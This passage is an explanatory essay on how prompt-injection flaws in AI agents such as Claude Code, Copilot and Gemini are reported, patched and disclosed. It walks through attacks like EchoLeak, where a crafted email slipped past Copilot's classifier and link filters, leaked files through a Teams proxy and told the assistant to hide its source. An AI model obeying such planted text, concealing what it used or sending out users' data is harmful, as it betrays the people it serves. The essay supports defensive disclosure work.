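All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. But Lyons reported that none of them had assigned a CVE identifier or issued an advisory when Guan published his post in April 2026. None answered her questions either, so the best evidence of their reasoning is what they wrote to Guan. The vulnerability label got security staff to read Guan's reports and pay him for them, but it did much less for the people using the products.

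### What changed afterwards

Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left Gemini with the same tools. He also said the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, because other commands could read the same secrets from system files. This was a prediction, as he hadn't tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code GitHub Action, a related Anthropic product. Anthropic had put the tool for running commands in a sandbox with secrets removed, but the tool for reading files ran outside it. In a lab test, a hostile prompt made the agent read a system file containing an access key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on 5 May.

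Microsoft began that work after seeing attempted prompt injections in public projects that used several companies' agents. In one case, the injected text got an agent to add hostile code to a documentation file. The project was a copy that Microsoft believes the attacker was using for practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* goes further and refers to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Microsoft's evidence supports the claim that people are trying these attacks, but it doesn't include a confirmed theft.

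In August 2026, the security firm Novee presented related attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had found them in the companies' own GitHub projects. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that this time Anthropic assigned an identifier, CVE-2026-54316. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the highest possible score, and changed how its agent decides what to trust when no person is present. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented that agents shouldn't trust a particular instruction file.

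The public record for Anthropic's identifier describes a more limited attack than Underhill's account, in which an attacker runs code and steals credentials. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code had approved every page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, which reproduces the advisory, says an attacker could make the agent request files from the attacker's own pages there, encoding stolen data in the download counts. This flaw had a medium severity score of 6.0, while Guan's scored 9.4 and received no identifier, so the score alone didn't determine whether a flaw got one.

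The wording of the record suggests a better explanation. The advisory mentions Claude Code's tendency to follow hostile text only as a precondition for the attack. The identifier was assigned to a mistake in a rule outside the model, with a known range of affected versions and a version that fixed it.

### Whether agent flaws should get identifiers

One argument against assigning identifiers to agent failures is that the behaviour belongs to the model. The Next Web describes injection flaws as closer to emergent behaviour than to bugs in code, with only partial remedies. If any of countless texts might make a model misbehave, numbering each one would overwhelm security teams without helping them fix anything. This is a good reason not to number prompts, but a weaker reason to leave out Comment and Control, because engineers can correct the mistakes behind it without changing the model. Anthropic's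 code passed every credential to the model's process, and GitHub's filter covered one process but missed another.

A second argument is that hosted services update themselves. When a maker fixes software that runs only on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once and no old copies remain in use. This applies fairly well to Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's systems, but badly to a tool that each project adds to its own workflow, because a project can pin a version and keep it after the maker releases a new one. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Even the advisory for Claude Code has to address both people on automatic updates, who already have the fix, and everyone else, who must install it.

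Updating a hosted service doesn't cancel a key that an attacker has already copied, so the second argument is wrong to imply that users need do nothing. The key's owner has to learn that it may have leaked and then replace it. In Comment and Control, the attacker could also delete the visible evidence, so a project might need to search its old logs. A maker can tell users this in an advisory even when there is nothing to install.

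Vulnerability scanners also don't flag a flaw that has no identifier. The warning in Anthropic's documentation helped people setting up the tool for the first time, but a team that had set it up months earlier had little reason to reread the page.

The CVE programme's rules allow identifiers for flaws in hosted services and AI products. Under version 4 of the rules, from 2024, the organisations that assign identifiers may not base a decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. They can also tag a record to show that a flaw exists only in a hosted service. But the assigning organisation is often the product's maker, which can decide that the reported behaviour is a known limitation rather than a vulnerability.

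Makers sometimes omit conventional flaws from their disclosures too. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes the flaw that the OECD's entry covers and that Guan also reported. Claude Code was supposed to contact only approved addresses, but its filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the filter would approve a permitted site while the computer connected to the attacker's. Although this was an ordinary programming error that couldn't be attributed to the model, Anthropic gave it no identifier and didn't mention it in the release notes, according to Guan.

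Anthropic replied that its own team had found the flaw first and had shipped the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. It had also made the code change in public. That is a fair answer about who deserved the credit, but it doesn't help a company that had relied on the filter since October and wanted to know whether its data had been at risk.

Even when a flaw has an identifier, the people it affects may not learn about it. In an earlier version of the same sandbox, a setting meant to block all outside traffic allowed all of it. This flaw received an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, but the record named a software library inside Claude Code. Guan complained that most Claude Code users had never heard of the library and had no other warning. A record for an agent flaw should therefore name the product people install as well as the faulty part.

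A reasonable test for assigning an identifier is whether the product's maker can name the control that failed and the versions affected. An advisory should require less, because users may have to replace a key or change a setting even when no version is safe. The flaw Novee found in OpenAI's Codex is a similar case. OpenAI could repair its own workflow, but Underhill reports that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, and they would have to make the change themselves.

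## How a private report becomes a fix and a public notice

Coordinated disclosure starts when someone outside the company notices a flaw and reports it privately, and an advisory comes near the end. The process developed around software that people install on their own machines, and some of its steps work differently for an agent that runs on its maker's servers.

### From discovery to publication

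Two international standards cover the maker's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving outsiders' reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the vulnerability in between. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates between researchers and makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111 and adds the duties of everyone else involved, including the organisations that run the product.

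The finder first confirms that the flaw is real. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advises makers to limit researchers to the least exploitation that will confirm a vulnerability. In the Alder and Birch test, one fake customer record in one test mailbox would be enough to prove the theft. The finder's report should describe the weakness and its likely harm, and include a small proof of concept.

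The maker then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing this within two or three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff might overlook a report or accidentally leak it. The maker's security team reproduces the problem and rates its severity. In doing so, the team shouldn't assume that customers have followed the maker's security advice.

Engineers write a fix and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. Before the maker announces anything, the reporter checks that the fix works, a step CERT/CC lists among the reporter's tasks. For example, one day after Perplexity made its first fix to Comet, Brave found that the fix was incomplete.

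Finally, both sides publish. The maker issues an advisory that anyone can read without logging in, and customers who run their own copy of the product install the fix. CISA tells makers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it. According to CERT/CC, silent fixes are a problem because installing patches takes effort, and people often put it off unless they know what the patch is for.

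### Deadlines, and makers who don't answer

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers this deadline tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also rejects a policy of always waiting for a patch because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act.

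The 45-day period can change. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists reasons to publish early, such as evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, or a maker that denies the flaw exists. Reasons to wait include severe potential harm and a maker that is still making progress in good faith. Conferences also affect timing because researchers who plan to speak at Black Hat in August want to publish by then.

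The agreement binds only the two sides that make it. An attacker or a researcher outside the agreement may find the same flaw during the embargo, the period in which both sides keep it private. CISA adds that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

Researchers can avoid arguments by stating their deadline clearly in advance. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, sets a 90-day deadline in one paragraph of its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but the policy's detailed timeline has the company publishing 30 days after the first report. A maker who received a report from Mindgard would have to ask which deadline applied.

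Some makers stop replying. CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor* treats a maker as non-responsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and an agreed publication date has passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, the reporter should wait until six weeks after the maker's last reply. The reporter can then ask a coordinator to step in, or publish alone after sending the maker a copy with a few days' notice. If the maker also ignores CERT/CC, the centre tries to warn other companies whose products depend on the faulty one, sends a final reminder, and publishes.

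Failing to respond to a vulnerability report can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaints against ASUS, HTC America and Fandango included allegations that the companies handled such reports inadequately.

### What changes when the product is an agent

Because results vary between runs, an engineer who tries a real attack a few times may mistakenly conclude that it doesn't work. The reporter can prevent this by giving the success rate and including logs of both successful and failed attempts.

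The engineer also has to test the same system the reporter used. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, because one model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

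A fix on the maker's servers makes retesting harder because it removes the old version. With installed software, a researcher can run the vulnerable and repaired versions side by side. When an attack on a hosted agent stops working, the cause may be a real fix, a filter that matches the attack's wording, an unrelated change to the model, or chance. The reporter should measure the attack's success rate carefully before the maker changes anything, and the maker should tell the reporter what it changed.

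Customers may need a public notice even when they have nothing to install, because they often can't find out on their own whether someone stole their data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in ShadowLeak, Radware's first inbox attack on ChatGPT, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers. A company that searched its own browsers and computers for traces might have found nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and acknowledged the fix in September, so customers had no public notice of the flaw for about a month after the fix.

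The CERT guide has no step for rechecking a fix a year later, because a patched program normally stays patched. But a new model can undo a fix to an agent, so the reporter may want to rerun the attack after a major update, even if the maker keeps the attack as a regression test.

Mindgard has adapted its policy to some of these differences. It accepts that a fix may leave the model unchanged and instead add a filter, change the system prompt or retrieve data differently. It judges a fix by how well it holds up, and may keep a case open if simply rewording the attack gets past the fix. If only retraining would solve the problem, Mindgard will consider giving the developer more time, as long as the developer protects users in the meantime.

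The fault may arise from how the model, the product and a connector interact, and each company involved can reasonably say that its own part worked as designed. Even when one company owns every part, a reporter may have to wait while several of its teams work out who should change what, as happened with EchoLeak.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security, a startup that sold protection for AI applications, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that can search an employee's mail, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee one email and later receive confidential data from the company's files, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

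*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account of how the attack passed each of Copilot's defences. The first defence was a classifier meant to stop hostile instructions before the model read them. Aim worded the attack email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.

The email then had to reach the model. Copilot searches for material relevant to each question, so Aim wrote a long email covering many office topics that Copilot would retrieve for more questions. When the employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot put the outsider's email into the same input as internal documents. Nothing stopped the model from following instructions in the email to use the rest of that input. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation" and regards it as the core of the flaw.

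To get the data out, the email made Copilot write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. Copilot had a filter that removed outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. A less common form, which the chat window also turned into a working link, got past the filter. At this stage, the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link.

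Images removed that requirement because browsers load them automatically, and the filter had the same gap for images. The next defence was the page's content security policy, which listed the sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's services were, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through that service, which forwarded the request, including the data, to the attacker's server.

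Copilot normally mentions the sources it used, which might have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline. The public vulnerability record and Goldman's interview with Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss help fill in the details.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim builds a working attack and reports it to Microsoft |
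| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix, and reserves the CVE identifier on 9 April |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw, then deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes CVE-2025-32711, and Aim publishes its research |

Even if Aim reported the flaw on the last day of January, 131 days passed before publication. Under CERT/CC's default rule, the flaw would have become public by 17 March, before Microsoft had attempted a fix. Gruss told Goldman that the delay was "on the (very) high side". He said this was partly because the flaw was new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim chose to wait for the complete fix, which the CERT guide's exceptions allowed because Microsoft was still working on the problem and an early announcement would have left customers exposed.

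It is unclear how much customers could have done to protect themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But in the public questions and answers on *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs says organisations can stop Copilot from using external emails. The two statements may refer to different times, since Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options. If Ravia is right about the period before the fix, publishing in March would have warned customers when they could do little except switch Copilot off.

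Microsoft says no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, also lists no known exploitation, but a US agency made that entry three days after publication, and there is no sign that it investigated separately. Microsoft was probably in the best position to know, since the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but outsiders can't check its claim.

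The record describes the flaw in one sentence, gives no version number, and carries a tag showing that the flaw existed only in a hosted service. It also contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft and the database's analysts agreed that an attacker needed no account and no help from the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft also judged that the attack crossed from one protected component into another and could slightly alter data, while the analysts judged that it did neither. Under the scoring formula, the crossing alone would raise 7.5 to 8.6. So a good part of the gap depends on whether an assistant that reads an outsider's email alongside internal files has crossed a security boundary, a question that ordinary software rarely raises so sharply.

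Aim describes EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind to need no specific action from the user. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of a data theft method that researchers had already found in a dozen products, including Copilot. In *Trust No AI* (2024), security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. That version required a click, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Despite that fix, Aim could still get data out through a link in Copilot's answers in January 2025.

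Rehberger also describes a flaw that could let Amazon Q for Business, a workplace assistant, leak data in the same way. Amazon fixed it by no longer displaying any links. This is somewhat less convenient for users, but unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on recognising every way of writing a link.

### Reports that makers closed

EchoLeak ended well because Microsoft kept working and Aim was willing to wait. Michael Bargury, another security researcher, has had more mixed results. *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025) describes attacks his team presented at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences that August and gives the status of each report.

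| Product | What an attacker could do | Status on 8 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Search the user's files for access keys and plant false memories | "Fixed", $1,111 bounty |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Extract a company's customer records from an agent open to the internet | "Fixed", $8,000 bounty |
| Cursor with a Jira connector | Steal credentials from a developer's computer | Closed as a known issue |
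| Salesforce Einstein | Replace the email addresses of a company's contacts | Closed, fix promised without a date |
| Google Gemini | Give the user false payment details or a phishing link | Closed, over 90 days after the report |
| Microsoft Copilot | Much the same as Gemini | Same status as Gemini |

In the Salesforce attack, an outsider entered hostile text in a web form that created customer support cases. When a salesperson asked Einstein about those cases, the text made the assistant change every contact's address to one the attacker controlled, so the attacker could read and alter the company's mail with its customers. According to Bargury, Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on a fix, that its security team doesn't provide timelines, and that it was closing the case.

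Salesforce did reply, so CERT/CC's test for a non-responsive maker doesn't quite apply. But a reporter with no date for a fix and no further updates can't tell a slow repair from an abandoned one. For this reason, CISA asks makers to set time frames and send regular progress reports, and CERT/CC says nobody has to wait indefinitely for a maker that doesn't appear to be making progress. Bargury published after more than 90 days, which seems reasonable. His attack affected only customers who had enabled an optional action, so Salesforce could have told them to switch that action off in the meantime.

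In the attack on Cursor's coding agent, an outsider emailed a company's support address, an automatic process turned the email into a Jira ticket, and a developer asked the agent to look at the ticket. Cursor replied that connectors to untrusted sources are a serious risk, and that it recommends reviewing each connector and using only those that read trusted content. The advice is sensible, but a developer may not know that strangers can create tickets. A maker that relies on such advice when rating a flaw also assumes that customers have already protected themselves, an assumption CISA warns against.

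Bargury writes that his attacks on Copilot from the previous year still worked. The new demonstration used a calendar invitation instead of an email. His account doesn't establish whether Microsoft had never fixed the flaws or a later change had undone the fixes.

### Flaws found under contract

A firm that tests an agent for its maker doesn't normally follow these steps. Mindgard excludes customer engagements from its disclosure policy and leaves them to each customer's contract. This usually causes little trouble when the flaw is in the customer's own product, because the customer has the report and can fix the flaw. Whether anyone else hears about it depends on the contract.

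A flaw in another company's component is harder to handle. Suppose the firm testing Alder's assistant finds that the mail connector, supplied by another company, drops the label identifying an outside sender whenever someone forwards a message. The assistant's maker can protect its own product by adding a check, but every other assistant that uses the connector is still exposed, and the connector's supplier doesn't know about the flaw.

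The best time to agree on how to report flaws in other companies' components is before the test. The contract can allow the testers to report these flaws to those companies, without naming the client or revealing its data, after giving the client a short time to protect itself. Without such a clause, the testers can ask the client to report the flaw or let them report it. Most clients have some reason to agree, since they would rather have a working connector than maintain a workaround.

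If the client refuses, the testers have few good options. They might reproduce the flaw on their own accounts, using nothing from the engagement, and report it as independent researchers. But the confidentiality terms may forbid this, and the client might doubt that the work was independent. They could also report through CERT/CC, a coordinator that withholds a reporter's name from the supplier on request. Telling the coordinator may itself breach the contract, so they would need legal advice first.

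When the fault seems to lie in the model, the testers should check whether the model behaves the same way outside the product. If it also follows the hostile text through the developer's ordinary API, they can report the fault without revealing anything about the client's design. If it doesn't, the fault is more likely in how the client assembled its instructions and tools.

Keeping findings private has drawbacks even when the client fixes everything. Trail of Bits published its account of the Comet audit ten months after the audit, and until then other browser makers couldn't use the findings to check their own assistants. A private finding also gets no identifier, and outsiders can't tell whether the client blocked a phrase or added a rule that would work elsewhere.

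A maker that had to publish every result might order a narrower test, or none. It would be enough to publish the pattern, the control that failed and the kind of repair, without the client's internal design.

### Bargury's case for open sharing

Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong habit for most prompt injections. His April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, starts from the premise that makers can't fix injections one at a time. He regards the weakness as a design choice, because an agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker, and each maker decides how much risk to accept.

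His next premise is that private reports create false assurance. A researcher reports a prompt, the maker blocks it, and both call the problem fixed. Customers relax although the agent is as easy to steer as before. His own record supports this premise. Beside both entries marked "fixed", he explains that the injection his team used no longer works, which is a much weaker claim. Still, the false assurance comes from how people describe the repair, and a maker that received the report privately could avoid it by publishing what it had and hadn't changed.

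He then argues that organisations can't make an informed choice about an agent without seeing vivid examples of what might go wrong, and that makers won't hold back powerful features unless the public is watching. Both points seem right, but they don't require immediate publication. EchoLeak got international press coverage after the fix, and the demonstration was just as vivid. The argument for publishing immediately is stronger when the maker doesn't plan a fix. Once Cursor had called the problem a known issue and closed the report, secrecy wouldn't have protected anyone for long.

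Bargury argues that researchers should share successful prompt injections openly and reserve private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture. He bases this partly on a comparison of prompts with malware, which security companies share openly as soon as they can.

The comparison with malware is weaker than it looks, because companies usually share malware that attackers already have, and publishing it does defenders little harm. Attackers may not know about an injection that a researcher wrote in a lab, so posting it could give them something new. CERT/CC makes the same distinction. It treats active exploitation as a reason to publish early, and otherwise sees little public benefit in gratuitous announcements. Bargury's rule would therefore suit the hostile prompts that Microsoft found in public code projects better than the one Aim wrote for Copilot.

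His exception for architecture also covers more cases than the essay suggests. Three weeks before *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury distinguished on his blog between soft boundaries, which depend on a model's judgement, and hard boundaries, which software enforces. As examples of hard boundaries in products of the time, he noted that Copilot didn't display images in the format EchoLeak had used, and that ChatGPT loaded an image only if the user had supplied its address. He wrote that only strict control of data flow had kept his team from attacks that needed no click. Amazon's decision to stop displaying links and Perplexity's block on local files are also hard boundaries, although Perplexity's block missed one address at first.

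A working attack usually breaks both kinds of boundary. In EchoLeak, the wording that fooled the classifier was a soft failure, and no maker could block every variation of it. The gap in the link filter and the open Teams service were hard failures, which engineers could fix. If Aim had published its attack email in January on the grounds that prompt injection is unfixable, anyone could have used it for about four months against companies that, by Aim's account, had no setting to stop it. Researchers often can't tell at first how much of an attack the maker can fix, so they have good reason to ask the maker before publishing.

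Bargury's answer is that hard boundaries don't always last. He wrote that they make agents less useful, and that makers were removing them under pressure to win customers. By his account, Microsoft had once stopped Copilot from producing links and later allowed them again. This is a good argument for publishing after a fix and naming the control that fixed it, so that outsiders notice if the maker removes it, but it doesn't show that researchers should publish before the fix.

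Embargoes may also protect users less than they used to. In May 2026, maintainers of open-source software debated this on a security mailing list, after AI tools began flooding them with reports. Jacob Bachmeyer argued there that secrecy slows repairs and may gain nothing if an attacker can find the same bug with the same tool. ROI AI (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that developers could make changes in public without revealing sensitive details, but that publishing the reports themselves was careless. The debate was about ordinary software bugs, but Bachmeyer's argument could also apply to agents, since automated attackers can now write injections. It supports shortening embargoes more than abolishing them.

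### Publishing the pattern and withholding the text

A researcher can also describe the pattern of an attack and the control that failed, but keep the working attack text private, as Pidathala did for Wingman. Bargury notes that defenders share a malware sample's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without containing it. A hash of a prompt would be nearly useless, because changing one word changes the hash. The closest equivalent is a description of the technique, which other makers can use to write and test their own variations.

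In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows only that a feature has a vulnerability can often find it, and the centre advises researchers, "Don't tease". A post in February 2025 announcing that emails could make Copilot leak files through its links would have told attackers where to look, even without any attack text. Publishing a partial description before a fix is therefore justified mainly when users can act on it. Salesforce's customers, for instance, could have switched off an optional action.

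Publishing the pattern of an attack is less risky after a fix, but the full text may still work on other products. Withholding the full text keeps a ready-made attack from less skilled attackers, though skilled ones can write their own. Withholding it also makes the researcher's claim harder to check. Aim published much of its working syntax after Microsoft's repair, so other engineers could see which forms of link the filter had missed and test their own filters against them.

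Before it publishes, CERT/CC generally gives details to people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including makers whose products aren't vulnerable. A researcher could do something similar with a prompt injection by publishing the pattern and the control that failed, and sending the working text privately to makers of similar agents so they can test it on their own products.

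## Where to report, legal protection, and flaws shared by several makers

Suppose an independent researcher is testing two assistants from rival makers on her own accounts. Both use the faulty mail connector from Alder's assistant, which removes the label marking a sender as external when someone forwards a message. Both also run on the same model, which tends to obey text laid out like a manager's approval. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, either assistant may send a customer record to the stranger. The two assistant makers, the connector's maker and the model's developer can each fix part of this problem, and she can't count on any of them to tell the others.

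| Whom she must tell | What it could change | What it needs to reproduce the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Connector provider | Keep the label on forwarded mail | Connector version, the original message, the forwarded copy, and what the connector returned |
| Model developer | Train the model to resist such text | Model version, how she accessed it and from which country, the full input, and the numbers of attempts and successes |
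| Maker of the first assistant | Stop customer data from reaching unapproved addresses | Product version, settings, approval steps, session identifiers, and logs of tool calls |
| Maker of the second assistant | The same, with its own controls | The same details from its own product |

The connector drops the label every time, with or without a model, so its provider may need only two messages. The other three companies need to know how often the attack works. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including this rate in reports about a model's outputs.

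She doesn't have to send everyone the same file. The connector's provider, for example, doesn't need the wording that fools the model. But all four companies should know that the others have a report and when she plans to publish. If one assistant's maker published early, anyone who read its advisory could try the same attack on the rival product.

### One report for several recipients

Before designing their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI failures. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations.

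The last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the eight include channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each of which accepts reports only about its own systems. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Only the forms from Google and CERT/CC include a question about whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, although recipients said they need this information to decide what to handle first. The researchers last checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

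They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted detailed ones. FLARE-AI is meant to suit both by including only the questions relevant to each case. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30.

A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could misuse the flaw, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. The software then produces a file that other organisations' systems can read, and suggests recipients based on the products involved. The reporter can choose who receives the file,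 or download it without sending it to anyone.

The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of possible recipients, but Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in their launch post of 1 July, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the site is still a demonstration. It delivers reports only to "a few organizations" that have agreed to receive them. The post doesn't name them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* confirms one link, to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle its cases. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, MITRE and Hugging Face advised on the design, and several of the advisers have committed to connecting their systems but may not have done so yet.

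Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In the tests so far, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, and the tests exposed confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination for later research, along with flaws that spread through dependencies on other companies' services. The form may therefore fit the connector in the invented case badly.

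Some of the researchers consulted worried that making reports easier to send would flood the system with near-identical ones. It could also make leaks more likely, since every organisation that receives details of an unfixed flaw could leak them. FLARE-AI lets the reporter choose who receives a report, but the reporter may not know which recipients need the details and which could wait.

### When makers disagree or don't answer

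Four companies can receive the same report through one form and still disagree about who is responsible. The connector's provider might say that it never meant the label as a security feature. The model developer might say that products shouldn't depend on a model to recognise a stranger's text, and the makers of the assistants might blame both suppliers. Customer records could still leak while they disagreed, even though each company would have a point.

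A neutral coordinator can check whether a flaw reported in one system also affects other vendors. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says the person reporting a flaw may not check this. When a report arrives through FLARE-AI, staff from CERT/CC and Carnegie Mellon's AI security team review it and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The coordinator can also set a single publication date, and under its 45-day default, one company's failure to respond need not delay a warning about the others.

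CERT/CC can't order anyone to repair a product, but according to Carnegie Mellon University, it can issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes that reach tool vendors, integrators and users. This is useful when a maker that assigns its own identifiers declines to issue one. MITRE, which oversees the assigning organisations, handles disputes. In the invented case, the dropped label should be the easiest part of the attack to get an identifier for, because it is a specific error in known versions of the connector. CERT/CC could use a vulnerability note to explain the rest of the attack and record which companies disagreed.

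A coordinator helps most when the companies disagree about facts, such as whether the attack works on a given version. If the model developer agrees that the attack works on its model but considers this acceptable, CERT/CC can do little except tell the public.

Longpre and others have proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* reported in April 2025 that the team was discussing a pilot with partners. Bugcrowd supports the idea and suggests such a center could route reports and manage publication dates. The link between FLARE-AI and VINCE gives part of this job to CERT/CC. That seems better than starting from nothing, because CERT/CC already has procedures and contacts for ordinary software.

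### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action, or action against an account, over research done in good faith and within stated rules. It binds only the company that makes it. The researcher in the invented case has attacked software from four companies without asking any of them, so she would need a safe harbour from each.

The most serious risk comes from computer-misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Act for good-faith security research. This policy guides federal prosecutors but doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it has no force in other countries. A safe harbour gives researchers some further protection, because a company that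 has authorised the research would struggle to claim that the access was unauthorised.

Whom a promise of legal protection covers depends on its wording. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who access a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw in good faith, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. This wording suits tests for break-ins better than tests for a model's misbehaviour. Someone who types ordinary requests into an assistant to see whether it will misreport its own actions may not be investigating a "security flaw".

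HackerOne (2026) released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorise testing of their AI systems. It complements the company's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which dates from 2022 and covers traditional software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that the new statement is meant to cover AI safety research and work on unintended behaviour. It protects a researcher only if the company whose product she tests has adopted it.

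Terms of service can forbid research that the law allows. Bugcrowd quotes a warning that such terms "may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection". Aim reverse engineered Copilot to find EchoLeak, and measuring a success rate over hundreds of attempts practically requires a script. A researcher may therefore have to break a developer's terms to collect the evidence the developer wants.

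A company can also close a researcher's account without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening bans. They want safety researchers to have the kind of protection that Congress has encouraged companies to give security researchers. OpenAI switched off its banning system for UK AISI's tests, but an independent researcher can't expect the same treatment. If she loses her account, she can't check whether a fix works.

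Exposing other people's data is the hardest legal risk to cover. If an attack makes an assistant reveal a stranger's email, the maker can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that the stranger won't. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* says that a clear statement of authorisation may help distinguish research from a data breach under many privacy laws, though some of those laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable breach. Researchers are safest using only their own accounts and stopping as soon as anyone else's data appears.

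HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* is broad, but it excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. With agents, it is often hard to tell what is borderline. For example, a researcher may plant a harmless test instruction for her own assistant in a public comment, where other people's assistants can also read it.

On its security page, OpenAI says it values "hackers acting in good faith", invites them to report flaws, and refers them to its bounty programme for the rules. An invitation to report isn't a promise of legal protection, so researchers need to read those rules before testing. No promise from OpenAI would stop a connector's provider from suing the researcher.

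### An uninvited test of a retailer's assistant

In March 2026, Rein Security tested a major retailer's shopping assistant as independent research. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays Rein's account, which is the only evidence of what happened.

The assistant could fetch outside websites when it compared products, so an attacker could feed it hostile text through a web page. The researchers found that the app's search box checked requests less strictly than the chat window. They obtained parts of the assistant's hidden prompt and details of its tools, and they say they then built an input that ran code in its backend. They also found access keys for Google Maps in the app's decrypted traffic.

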